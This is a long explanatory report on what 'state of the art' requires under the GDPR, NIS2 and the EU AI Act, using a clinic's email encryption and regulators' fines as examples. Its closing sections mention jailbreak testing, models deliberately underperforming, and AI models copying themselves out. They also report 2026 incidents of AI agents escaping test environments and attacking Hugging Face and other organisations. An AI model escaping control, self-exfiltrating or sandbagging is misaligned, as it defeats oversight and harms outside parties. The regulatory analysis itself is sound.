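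| State of the art | A rating for each option, with its source and date |
| Cost | Purchase, upkeep and staff time for each option over the same five years |
| Effect | Content encryption stops the mail company's staff from reading messages, but does not prevent wrong addresses |
| Decision | Content encryption for all results and referrals, approved by the directors |
| Residual risk | Messages to the wrong address, which the clinic addresses with training |
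| Checks | The share of results that leave the clinic encrypted, counted every month |
| Next review | In one year, or sooner after an incident, a published attack or a large change in price |

The row on harm follows ENISA's method. The organisation rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and uses the highest rating, so the clinic's overall harm rating is very high even though a day without email would do less damage. ENISA lets an organisation adjust the resulting risk level, but only with adequate justification. If the clinic lowers its risk level from high to medium, perhaps to avoid paying for a second login factor, it should record what the standard method missed.

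The clinic should document the options it rejected as carefully as the one it chose, keeping the quotes it received and noting why it turned each product down. "Too expensive" is a weak note because nobody can check it. An authority can test a more specific reason, such as "€9,000 a year more than content encryption, for protection against attacks that our mail company already blocks".

The reviews the EDPB expects also cover older systems and the work of outside processors. The clinic therefore has to ask its mail company for evidence at each review rather than copy last year's answer. It may use standards and published lists to save time, but it still has to assess its own processing case by case.

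### Common errors

A clinic deciding whether to use encryption should compare the cost with the reduction in harm to patients, even if it can describe that reduction only in words. If it compares the cost with its expected fine instead, it will nearly always decide against encryption, because that comparison leaves out the harm to patients. Comparing the cost with turnover shows only whether the clinic can afford encryption, not what encryption would achieve.

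Organisations also often price a single product, find it too expensive and stop looking. The EDPB lets them use cost to choose between effective measures, so they need at least two to compare. If the clinic rejects one encryption product, it still has to consider a cheaper one, a secure website or the post.

Another mistake is to count only the first year's costs. Content encryption costs the clinic €20,000 in the first year and €2,300 in each later year, so a one-year budget makes its annual cost look more than three times as high as the average over five years. A one-year budget also makes services with a low entry price and a high monthly fee look cheaper than they are. The clinic should compare every option over the same period, ideally the time it expects to keep the system.

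Borrowed numbers can also give a false sense of precision. The 25% chance of a violation comes from survey data on Italian companies, and the clinic cannot assume that it faces the same risk. It could repeat the calculation with 5% and 50%. The uncertainty doesn't matter much unless the decision changes, in which case the clinic needs to research its own risk.

Finally, organisations forget that prices change as well as technology. Suppose the clinic rejected content encryption in 2020 because it was too expensive and few outside doctors could open the messages. If the price has since halved and most practices now have compatible software, neither reason still applies, and the clinic needs a new quote before it rejects encryption again.

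## How authorities and courts check the assessment

A supervisory authority usually examines an organisation's security only after a breach. By then it knows which weakness the attacker used, but the organisation did not know this when it chose its measures. The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a breach does not in itself prove that the measures were inadequate. Authorities and judges therefore have to weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risk. They have explained how they did this in several British, Polish and German cases.

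### Tuckers Solicitors

In August 2020 attackers used ransomware to encrypt 972,191 files at Tuckers, a British criminal law firm, according to Lewis Silkin's *When bundling goes wrong* (2022). Freshfields reports that the attackers published 60 court bundles, the sets of documents that lawyers prepare for a hearing, on the dark web. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, fined the firm £98,000 in March 2022. It found a breach of the security principle in Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR, but it also considered the state of the art and the cost in deciding what the firm should have done.

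The ICO fined a criminal law firm whose network could be accessed from outside with only a username and password. Legal Futures' *Top criminal law firm fined £98,000 for cyber-security "negligence"* reports that the ICO described multi-factor authentication as "a comparably low-cost preventative measure". The ICO's conclusion, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Failure to patch and introduce MFA led to £98k ICO fine*, cited the sensitivity of the data, the state of the art and the cost in one sentence, without giving a figure for any of them.

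Tuckers also took until June 2020 to install a security update available since January. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, had announced in January that it was investigating attacks on the critical vulnerability the update fixed. According to Data Protection Report's *The UK's ICO issues a monetary penalty notice to professional services firm* (2022), the ICO said that since the update cost relatively little to install, the firm should not have continued processing such sensitive data with a known critical vulnerability. This resembles the EDPB's view that an organisation without an effective measure must stop the processing.

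Tuckers had stored the archived bundles unencrypted. The ICO accepted that encryption might not have prevented the attack, but thought it would have reduced the risk to the people named in the files. Freshfields adds that encryption was the norm in the legal sector, which would make it a generally accepted rule of technology. The ICO could therefore find against Tuckers on this point without deciding what the state of the art was.

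### Advanced Computer Software

Advanced supplies software to the NHS, Britain's public health service, and to care providers, and acts as their processor, as the mail company does for the clinic. In August 2022 an attacker logged in to one of its products with a valid username and password, then probably used a Windows flaw called Zerologon to take over an administrator's account. Microsoft had released a fix two years earlier. The attacker copied data about 79,404 people, including information on how to get into the homes of 890 of them. Advanced took systems offline to contain the attack, and its customers were without the affected products for 18 to 284 days.

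The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Advanced set the fine at £3,076,320, about half of the £6.09 million it had first proposed. It was based on Article 32. The ICO took the state of the art and the cost separately for each missing measure:

| | Finding and fixing weaknesses | Multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|
| What was missing | Regular scans of the health systems, and a reliable record of installed updates | A second factor on the product through which the attacker entered |
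| Yardsticks for the state of the art | ISO/IEC 27002 (2017 edition) and the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme, which allows 14 days for critical updates | Guidance from Citrix (2016) and the NCSC (2018), Cyber Essentials, and the ICO's own advice on passwords |
| Reasoning on cost | Advanced already used a scanning tool in its other systems and introduced such controls in the health systems after the attack | Advanced had a tested solution before the attack |

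Advanced had advice six years before the attack from Citrix, which made the remote access software that the attacker logged in through. The NCSC recommends scanning at least once a month. Advanced had bought suitable tools but ran only two scans of web applications in its health systems. It pointed to its penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, but the ICO found them too infrequent to replace regular scanning.

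Advanced had skipped multi-factor authentication because it planned to replace the older products and believed that customers would resist the extra step, not because of the price. Some of the customers' staff were part-time cleaners or contract workers without a company device that could serve as a second factor. The ICO recognised that introducing the measures might have been complex, but considered them achievable. It noted that Advanced could produce no evidence from before the attack that customers were reluctant, and it would not have accepted reluctance as a reason anyway.

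If the clinic's mail company leaves out a second factor because it expects the clinic to complain, it should at least offer the measure, recommend it and keep a record of the clinic's answer.

Advanced required a second authentication factor for the products that held about 95% of the personal data in its health systems. The attacker got in through a product that held some of the remaining 5% and reached the rest of the environment from there. Rating each product separately would have missed this problem, and TeleTrusT's method has the same weakness.

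Advanced could not prove that it had fixed Zerologon on the server the attacker used. It had no accurate record of its updates, and the engineers who rebuilt the server had overwritten the traces. The ICO counted the missing evidence against the company, together with its unsystematic handling of updates. An organisation that installs an update but keeps no record of it may therefore be treated as if it had never installed it.

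The ICO held Advanced to a higher standard than a much smaller organisation because of its size, its experience and the data it processed. It also found that any savings from leaving out the measures were unlikely to have been significant. Advanced put the cost of responding to the attack at more than £21 million, nearly seven times the fine.

### Capita

Capita is a British outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and other services for large organisations. On 22 March 2023 an employee downloaded a malicious file. Capita's software detected it within ten minutes and raised an alert with the second-highest priority, but Capita did not isolate the device for 58 hours. The attacker took over a powerful administrator account in little more than four hours, and eventually copied data about 6.66 million people. Capita admitted the infringements and settled. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025)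 fined two group companies a combined £14 million, down from a proposed £45 million.

The ICO's first complaint against Capita was that the attacker could move through its network easily. A company can prevent this by dividing its systems into tiers, so that an account for managing ordinary computers does not work on the servers that control the network. It can also give administrators special rights only for as long as they need them. The NCSC had recommended tiers since February 2018, and Microsoft had published similar guidance. The ICO concluded that the state of the art included "many different solutions" for the risk and that Capita had used none of them.

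On cost, the ICO conceded more to Capita than to Advanced. It accepted that these controls were complex, resource-intensive and potentially costly in a network of that size. It weighed this against the security they would bring and the risk to people, and considered it reasonable to expect more from Capita than from a smaller company with fewer resources. Capita's own testers had reported the underlying weakness in August 2022 and in January and February 2023. Capita had also begun a project to control administrator accounts but had not finished it by the time of the attack, so it could not argue that it had examined the risk and found the remedy too expensive.

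The slow response to the alert was harder to judge, because no official document sets a response time. The ICO looked up the times that 16 competing security services advertised for comparable alerts on a government procurement site. They ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. Capita's internal target was to respond to 95% of such alerts within one hour, but in every month from November 2022 until the attack it did so for fewer than 30%.

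Capita objected that its target was an ambitious internal goal, not a legal duty, and that the ICO had exceeded its remit by using it. The ICO replied that it has to examine an organisation's internal measures as well as common industry practice. The law firm HSF Kramer comments in *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches* that organisations that break their own policies find it hard to deny that those policies describe known risks.

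The objection has some force, because companies might respond by setting easier targets. Comparing them with competitors reduces this danger, since a company with a two-day target would stand out. But the times for the 16 services were advertised promises, and the ICO did not know how often the services kept them. Even so, Capita took more than 14 times as long as the slowest time promised.

Capita often had a single analyst on duty, while the ICO thought three would be typical for a company of Capita's size. When Capita pointed to its financial position, the ICO answered that the company had more than doubled the number of analysts after the attack, so it could have done so earlier.

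### Morele.net and the need for expert evidence

In the British cases the authority decided for itself what the state of the art was. Polish courts have asked whether an authority is competent to do this. In September 2019 Poland's data protection authority, UODO, fined the online shop Morele.net PLN 2,830,410 after attackers obtained data about 2.2 million people. The company wanted an independent expert to assess its security measures, but UODO refused. UODO's *Court dismissed an appeal against the decision of the President* (2020) reports that a Warsaw court upheld the fine.

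The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the decision in February 2023. According to UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024), the judges thought the authority should have shown that it knew enough to assess the company's safeguards. In their view, it should have appointed an expert or written down its own analysis of the security standard, so that the company could respond to it.

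UODO's president, Nowak (2023), protested to the head of the court about the "dangerous direction" of the ruling. UODO's *DPA President does not agree with questioning of his independence* (2023) argued that many of the authority's staff had over 20 years' experience of inspecting IT systems, and that the court was undermining the authority's independence. If every technical judgment needed an outside expert, enforcement would become slower and more expensive.

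But the court had left UODO a cheaper option than an expert's report, which was to put an internal analysis in the case file. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, Morele.net had to show what it had done and why. UODO's claim that this fell short of the state of the art was a separate claim about technology, and the company could not contest it without seeing the reasoning, which an internal analysis would provide. Judges do not always need an expert's report either, because the Court of Justice held in the same judgment of December 2023 that they may not treat one as a systematically necessary and sufficient means of proof.

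For its new decision in January 2024, UODO wrote the analysis itself and again appointed no expert. Morele.net accused the employees who wrote it of bias and asked UODO to exclude them. UODO refused, because the same objection would have disqualified all its employees. It found that the company had left some data unencrypted, had no two-factor authentication, did not monitor its network traffic adequately, and had never considered the risk of logins from a public network. The new fine was PLN 3,819,960, about 35% more than the first.

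The Warsaw court upheld this decision in September 2024. According to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the complaint Morele.net against the decision* (2024), the court found that UODO's staff had sufficient knowledge and that UODO had properly justified refusing an expert. The company announced a further appeal in *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication*.

Chambers' *DPA decisions imposing administrative fines annulled* reports a case similar to Morele.net. In October 2022 the same Warsaw court annulled a fine of more than PLN 4.9 million against the energy company Fortum, in a judgment that was not yet final. In both cases the courts criticised how the authority had conducted its proceedings. That gives a fined organisation a reason to ask for the authority's technical analysis, although Morele.net's procedural victory gained it only time.

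### German courts on encrypted email

German courts have disagreed about the measure the clinic is considering. In December 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig decided a dispute over an invoice for about €15,000 that a contractor had emailed to a private customer. Someone changed the bank details, and the customer paid a stranger. The court held that the customer still owed the money but could set damages of the same amount against it, because the contractor had breached the GDPR.

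The court considered transport encryption insufficient for an invoice that exposed the customer to such a high financial risk. It regarded end-to-end encryption, a form of content encryption, as the method of choice. It expected even a medium-sized trade business to make the necessary effort, and noted that businesses that found this too burdensome could send invoices by post.

Two earlier courts had asked for less:

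- The Administrative Court in Mainz ruled in December 2020 on a lawyer whom the regional data protection authority had reprimanded for using transport encryption alone. It annulled the reprimand and held that transport encryption is generally adequate, even for lawyers, unless there are signs of a particular risk.
- The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe ruled in July 2023 on a used car that one company had sold to another. The buyer had paid a fraudster after receiving an email with false bank details. The court found that the seller had no duty to use end-to-end encryption, and the buyer had to pay again.

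The Karlsruhe and Schleswig rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Karlsruhe court did not apply the GDPR, because the data concerned a company. It considered the level of security that people doing business could legitimately expect, a standard closer to common practice than to the state of the art.

The Mainz and Schleswig courts applied the same article to the same technology and reached different conclusions, mainly because they assessed the risk differently. The Mainz judges did not think that a lawyer's duty of confidentiality made every email high-risk, whereas the Schleswig case involved a customer who stood to lose €15,000. In TeleTrusT's terms, the Mainz court was satisfied with an accepted rule of technology, while the Schleswig court expected the contractor to reach the state of the art.

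The Schleswig court's reasoning could extend to any large invoice, in which case thousands of small businesses would have to buy encryption software that their customers may be unable to use. Encryption would also be of limited help against an attacker who controls the sender's mailbox and its keys. A phone call to confirm new bank details is cheaper and would stop many frauds of this kind. A court that compares measures only by their technical strength can miss such alternatives.

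The clinic should not rely much on the more lenient Mainz ruling. In their guidance, the German data protection authorities ask for end-to-end encryption, together with a stronger form of transport encryption, when a loss of confidentiality would put people at high risk. Disclosing an HIV result is more likely to do so than disclosing most invoices. Content encryption is also cheap for a clinic of this size, so cost is a weak reason to prefer the Mainz ruling.

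### Cross-border decisions and NIS2

The EDPB's *Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification* (2024) is a digest of decisions on security in cross-border cases. The authority in a company's home country makes these decisions together with its counterparts elsewhere. The contractors who compiled the digest searched the EDPB's public register of final decisions in July and August 2023. Most of the digest deals with Article 32, according to Bird & Bird's *EDPB's case digest on security of processing and data breach notification*.

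The digest covers accidental disclosure as well as hacking and ransomware, so it can help the clinic with its misdirected letters, on which the British notices offer little. But it leaves out purely national cases such as Haga's. The EDPB also says the contractors' views do not necessarily reflect its position, so the clinic would do better to cite the original decision than the digest's summary of it.

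All of these cases concern data protection law, except the Karlsruhe case, which concerns contract law. An authority applying NIS2 could use much the same technical documents but would weigh the consequences differently. In the Advanced case, the ICO considered the disruption of NHS services, but it began with the people whose data the attacker had copied. Under NIS2, a product outage of up to 284 days would itself be central to the assessment.

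### How often cost succeeds as a defence

Cost did not excuse a missing measure for Tuckers, Advanced, Capita or the Schleswig contractor, and the Haga hospital's argument about the hours needed to check its logs also failed. Cost may still sometimes justify leaving a measure out. When an authority accepts such a reason, it has no infringement to fine, so the decision is less likely to become public. The published cases are also mostly about basic measures, and few organisations have had to defend rejecting a new and expensive one.

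The ICO rarely needs to know the price. In its reasoning on cost, it put no figure on the missing measures in either the Advanced or the Capita case. It asked whether cost could really have been the obstacle, and three facts made that implausible:

- The organisation already owned the measure, as Advanced did with its scanning tool.
- It had given a different reason for the omission when the matter first came up.
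- It introduced the measure soon after the attack.

The ICO almost excludes cost from the assessment of measures it regards as fundamental. In the Advanced case, it said that organisations of all sizes should budget for such controls so that cost would not prevent their use. This is reasonable for free updates but less so for Capita's analysts, whose salaries are a recurring cost. The ICO did weigh that cost in Capita's case, but it did not estimate how much each additional analyst would reduce risk.

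Arguments about risk and procedure have done better than arguments about cost. The lawyer in Mainz won because the court considered the risk ordinary, and the Polish companies won, at least for a time, because the authority had not properly supported its findings. An organisation that rejects an expensive measure therefore has a stronger case if it can show that the measure would have done very little to protect people. An authority will probably not accept price alone as a reason, particularly from a large organisation.

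### Which documents authorities use

The British notices rely most on free national guidance. The ICO cited NCSC advice in both 2025 cases, which gives deadlines and frequencies that an investigator can check, such as monthly scans and updates within 14 days. ISO standards are usually too general to provide these. In the Advanced case, the ICO quoted ISO 27002 for the principle that organisations should deal with vulnerabilities in good time, and Cyber Essentials for what "in good time" means.

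In the Advanced case, the ICO used NIST's severity rating of 10 out of 10 for Zerologon to show how urgent the update was. In the Capita case, it used NIST's incident-handling guides and noted that the company had itself adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework.

Capita also held an ISO 27001 certificate, which the ICO mentioned when it listed the standard among its benchmarks. The certificate did not protect Capita. Advanced's Cyber Essentials Plus certificate did not protect it either, and covered its corporate systems but not the health systems that the attacker entered.

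Suppliers' documents are useful when they come from the maker of the product in question. Microsoft, for example, knows best how to protect Windows accounts. But the ICO also relied on a product data sheet as evidence that Capita could have acted faster. The data sheet, which is an advertisement, promised that Capita's detection software could contain threats "with a single click". An authority in Poland might have to support such a finding with its own analysis.

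The ICO now also judges security against its past penalty notices. According to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025), the ICO referred to earlier notices when it determined the industry standards for Advanced. The clinic's mail company could treat the notices against Tuckers and Advanced as a short list of measures that it would need an exceptional reason not to have.

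### The danger of hindsight

An authority can unknowingly judge an old decision by newer knowledge. A simple check is to look at the dates of the documents the authority relied on. The table compares the dates of some documents the ICO used with the start of the infringement it found.

| Case and measure | Yardstick and its date | Infringement from |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, second factor | Citrix, 2016; NCSC, 2018 | May 2018 |
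| Advanced, updates within 14 days | Cyber Essentials 3.0, January 2022 | May 2018 |
| Capita, tiers for administrators | NCSC, February 2018 | May 2018 |
| Capita, penetration tests | CIS Controls 8.1 (a list of security measures from a US non-profit), June 2024 | May 2018 |
| Capita, response to alerts | Competitors' advertised times, checked after the attack | September 2022 |

The ICO was careful with some of these dates. It used the version of Cyber Essentials in force when Advanced was attacked, and noted that the CIS Controls had included penetration tests since 2015. But a document from January 2022, though good evidence about an attack in August 2022, is weak evidence about 2018. The 16 competitors may also have advertised slower times in March 2023 than when the ICO checked.

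Measures adopted after an attack need the same caution. They show that a measure was technically possible, but not that it was proportionate beforehand, because an organisation will spend far more after losing millions of records than on a risk that seemed remote. If authorities routinely treat repairs as admissions, organisations also have a reason to delay them. The ICO partly offset this incentive by counting Advanced's response to the attack in the company's favour when it set the fine.

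The ICO's finding that Capita gave the alert too low a priority is open to a similar doubt, because Capita said it had not identified the malicious program when its software first detected it. The finding about the delay is much stronger, since Capita missed its own deadline for the priority it had assigned.

The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the breach. It can help a careful organisation, such as a clinic with a dated record of its decision, but it counted against Capita, because its testers had described the weakness seven months earlier. A record is only useful if it is honest about doubts, which means an authority will also read every warning the clinic wrote down and then ignored.

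## What "state of the art" means in the AI Act and its Code of Practice

Like the GDPR and NIS2, the EU's AI Act doesn't define "state of the art". The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act does, and it sets a more advanced standard than data protection authorities do when they interpret the GDPR.

### Three articles of the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI products according to the danger they pose. It sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The phrase "state of the art" matters most in three articles.

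| | Article 8 | Article 50(2) | Article 55(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Duty | Meet the Act's requirements for such systems | Mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it |
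| Wording | Take into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Take into account "the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" |
| Mentions cost | No | Yes | No |

Article 8 could affect the clinic if it bought software to decide which emergency patients to treat first, because the Act classes such software as high-risk. The supplier would have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

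The words "generally acknowledged" make the standard in Articles 8 and 50(2) less demanding. A new method doesn't count until others in the field recognise it. This brings the standard close to the "generally accepted rules of technology" in the German scheme.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act is the nearest equivalent to Article 32 of the GDPR. A company that makes an image generator can weigh the cost of a watermark against what it achieves, and the Act requires the marking to be reliable only as far as technically feasible.

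The third provision, Article 55 of the AI Act, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which can cause systemic risk. Tests of these models must reflect the state of the art, which is a stricter requirement than taking it into account. A developer that considers current testing methods but uses outdated ones does not comply.

But the phrase covers only the tests. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but it doesn't tie those duties to the state of the art. It never mentions cost. Since legislators included the costs of implementation in Article 50(2) of the same law, the omission looks deliberate. A provider could still argue from proportionality, a general principle of EU law, that the Commission may not demand an enormous expense for a trivial gain in safety. That argument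 would be easier to make if Article 55 listed cost as a factor.

### The Code and its signatories

Providers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official text, in three chapters, and lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

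The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

### Best practice and the state of the art

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define three terms that determine how advanced a measure has to be:

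- Best practice is what providers of these models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks.
- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- An appropriate measure is one that is "suitable and necessary" for its purpose. It may come from best practice, from the state of the art or from more innovative methods beyond both.

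Best practice depends on acceptance among practitioners, like the generally accepted rules of technology. The Code's "state of the art" is nearer to the German "state of science and technology", the formula for nuclear power stations, because it includes research and doesn't require a product to be on the market. In the clinic's case, the Code's definition could cover the published email encryption design that nobody sells, which the EDPB's market test excludes. The match isn't exact, because the definition also mentions technology and governance, and a provider could argue that an untested design is not yet at the forefront of either.

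With so few companies involved, best practice is an unstable standard. In a group of eight providers, two or three could keep a safeguard from becoming best practice by refusing to recognise it. Under the definition of the state of the art, no provider can hold it back by withholding approval.

Under the Code's definition, once every provider adopts a method from the forefront and accepts it as the best, that method becomes best practice, and the state of the art has to be something newer. On a literal reading, a provider could use the best known method and still fall short because its competitors use it too. The drafters almost certainly did not mean this. They ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

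The Act itself suggests a lower level than the Code does. Legislators wrote in a recital that harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request, are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". Committees agree on these standards by consensus, and most of their content would count as best practice rather than state of the art under the Code's glossary. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for these duties is published, so the Code's definition may last only a few years.

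### Stricter rules for tests than for safeguards

Samwald and colleagues require the state of the art in some parts of the chapter and leave more room in others.

| Part of the chapter | Level required |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a provider explains how it manages systemic risks | State of the art when the provider writes it, "at least" state of the art after updates |
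| Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates | At least the state of the art |
| Elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do before measuring it | At least the state of the art |
| Tests of whether safety mitigations work | At least the state of the art |
| Safety mitigations themselves (Measure 5.1) | Appropriate, including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
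| Security mitigations (Measure 6.2) | Appropriate to the provider's security goal |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate |

The split follows Article 55, in which the state of the art also applies to evaluation, and it makes practical sense. Suppose a provider uses a simple, two-year-old filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. Measure 5.1 doesn't oblige the provider to buy a newer one, but the provider has to test the old one with current attack techniques, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and further training that weakens the model's refusals. The old filter is good enough if it holds and the remaining risk is acceptable, and a new filter has to meet the same standard.

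The quality of the tests therefore determines the quality of the safeguards. In these tests, providers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and guard against the model deliberately performing badly. They must also consider how far users have already got around their safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken over time. A provider that tested its filter only against two-year-old jailbreaks would learn little about how well the filter works now.

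Even good tests can miss attacks invented later, so providers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also update their report on any of their most capable models on the market at least every six months if the model has changed. A material improvement in evaluation methods can be a reason to update the report sooner. Providers must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, whereas TeleTrusT aims to revise its guideline every two years.

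The standard for a state-of-the-art framework is much less clear than the standard for a state-of-the-art test. A tester can show that one technique uncovers abilities that another misses. Nobody can test two governance documents against each other this way, so the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, would probably have to compare each framework with competitors' versions and with published proposals.

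### When a less advanced method is enough

The gap between tests and safeguards is smaller than it looks, because signatories recognise in recital (a) of the chapter that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. Germany's NIS2 law also allows departures from the state of the art for good reason, but the Code allows them only for this one.

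A provider can sometimes meet this condition for an evaluation. If a small model fails basic biology questions even after thorough elicitation, a simple test may show conclusively that it can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and a months-long study with volunteers would add nothing. Conclusive proof is much harder to get for a safeguard, because a hundred failed attempts to get past a filter don't show that the next one will fail.

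This is in tension with Measure 5.1, which requires a safeguard to keep the risk acceptable. A risk can be acceptable without being conclusively ruled out. A provider with an older but robust filter could therefore rely on the measure against a critic who cites the recital. The provider has the better textual argument, because recitals guide interpretation and this one contains the word "often". Still, the recital gives the AI Office a good reason to ask why the provider did not choose a more advanced filter.

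Under Measure 10.1, the provider must keep track of its key decisions and its "justifications" for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one. It may wait to compile these reasons until the AI Office asks for them, so they can be scattered across emails and meeting notes before then. Keeping records that way would be as unwise for a model developer as for the clinic.

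Measure 10.1 covers only the methods a provider relies on. It doesn't expressly require the provider to explain why it rejected the alternatives, though those reasons are often more revealing.

### Security: an objective, a measure and an alternative

The phrase "state of the art" does not appear in the chapter's rules on protecting models from theft. Instead, each provider sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. An appendix lists objectives, each with at least one measure for reaching it.

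One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, while the provider stores or transports them. The listed measure is encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys stored on a dedicated security chip. A provider may use a different measure, for example because its data centres work differently, but it must achieve the same objective and justify the measure in its report to the AI Office.

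This is stricter than ISO 27001, which lets an organisation leave out a control if it gives a reason. It is also more flexible than a fixed list, since a provider can replace an outdated measure without waiting for an amendment to the Code. The Code qualifies some of the listed measures, including independent security reviews and confidential computing, with the words "as appropriate".

Many of the other measures, such as multi-factor authentication, filters for suspicious email attachments and regular software updates, would be familiar to the clinic. These are accepted rules of technology, or close to them, although the Commission's page describes the whole chapter as "concrete state-of-the-art practices". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "a minimum standard of practice", which fits the security appendix better than it fits the glossary.

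The chapter also describes an attacker whom every provider must be able to resist:

- roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months of work and a budget of up to €1 million for the operation
- major attack infrastructure that already exists, but no prior access to the target.

If "several months" means six, the budget is about €17,000 per person per month, including tools. A criminal group could afford that, but a well-funded intelligence service could spend far more. Providers also have to plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect, so a provider that expects a foreign government to target its models has to plan for more than the €1 million team. The glossary includes AI models among possible insiders, in case a model copies itself out of the company's systems.

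The GDPR has no comparable test. The clinic has to decide for itself which attackers to plan for, and an authority may later assume different ones. A model developer can hire ten testers for several months and see whether they get in. The test also gets harder without anyone rewriting it, because the same €1 million buys a stronger attack as hacking tools improve. A defence that was adequate in 2025 may therefore fail later.

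Providers may phase in these protections as a model becomes more capable. They need none for a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### How cost enters without being named

The word "cost" does not appear in the Safety and Security chapter, which mentions money mostly as something providers have to spend. They must give their evaluation teams adequate staff, engineering support, computing power and time, with 20 working days suggested as appropriate for most evaluations. Management must oversee the allocation of financial resources in proportion to the systemic risks.

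Cost can still influence the outcome in several ways. The most general is proportionality, which recital (c) ties to the risk without mentioning what the provider can afford. The recital refers in particular to how closely a provider examines a risk and how much it documents and reports. The chapter also lets a provider reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and skip some steps for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

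Small and slightly larger companies can write less detailed reports, put one person in charge of oversight where a larger company would need a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These concessions reduce administrative work, but they don't allow a small company to release a model with a weaker safeguard than a large one would need. The EDPB takes a similar position on small businesses.

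The drafters come closest to addressing the cost of implementation when they discuss efficiency. Under recital (f), a provider that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means is advancing the state of the art, and others should consider adopting its method. This matches the EDPB's view that an organisation may choose the cheaper of two effective measures. The recital also favours safeguards that block dangerous uses while preserving useful ones, such as biomedical research. For a company that sells access to a model, turning away legitimate researchers may well cost more than running a filter.

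A provider can't excuse an inadequate safeguard by saying it couldn't afford an adequate one. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market until the risk is acceptable. The EDPB takes a similar position on the clinic's email, although recital 83 of the GDPR leaves some room for argument in that case.

Cost can also influence safeguards less visibly, through the criteria each provider writes for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider must justify these criteria, but if a safeguard is expensive, it has a motive to define acceptable risk generously, and it could do so without mentioning cost. An authority looking for the influence of cost would do best to compare several providers' criteria and ask why one tolerates more risk than the others.

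### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules against them for the first year, so the AI Office held technical discussions with them instead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

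The AI Office began by requesting information from providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which may be when the Commission made the requests public. Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways* and whose law firm represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. One set of requests covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

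Incidents over the summer had made the security questions urgent. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that in mid-July, agents running on two OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

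The Commission took a harder tone in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases.

It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

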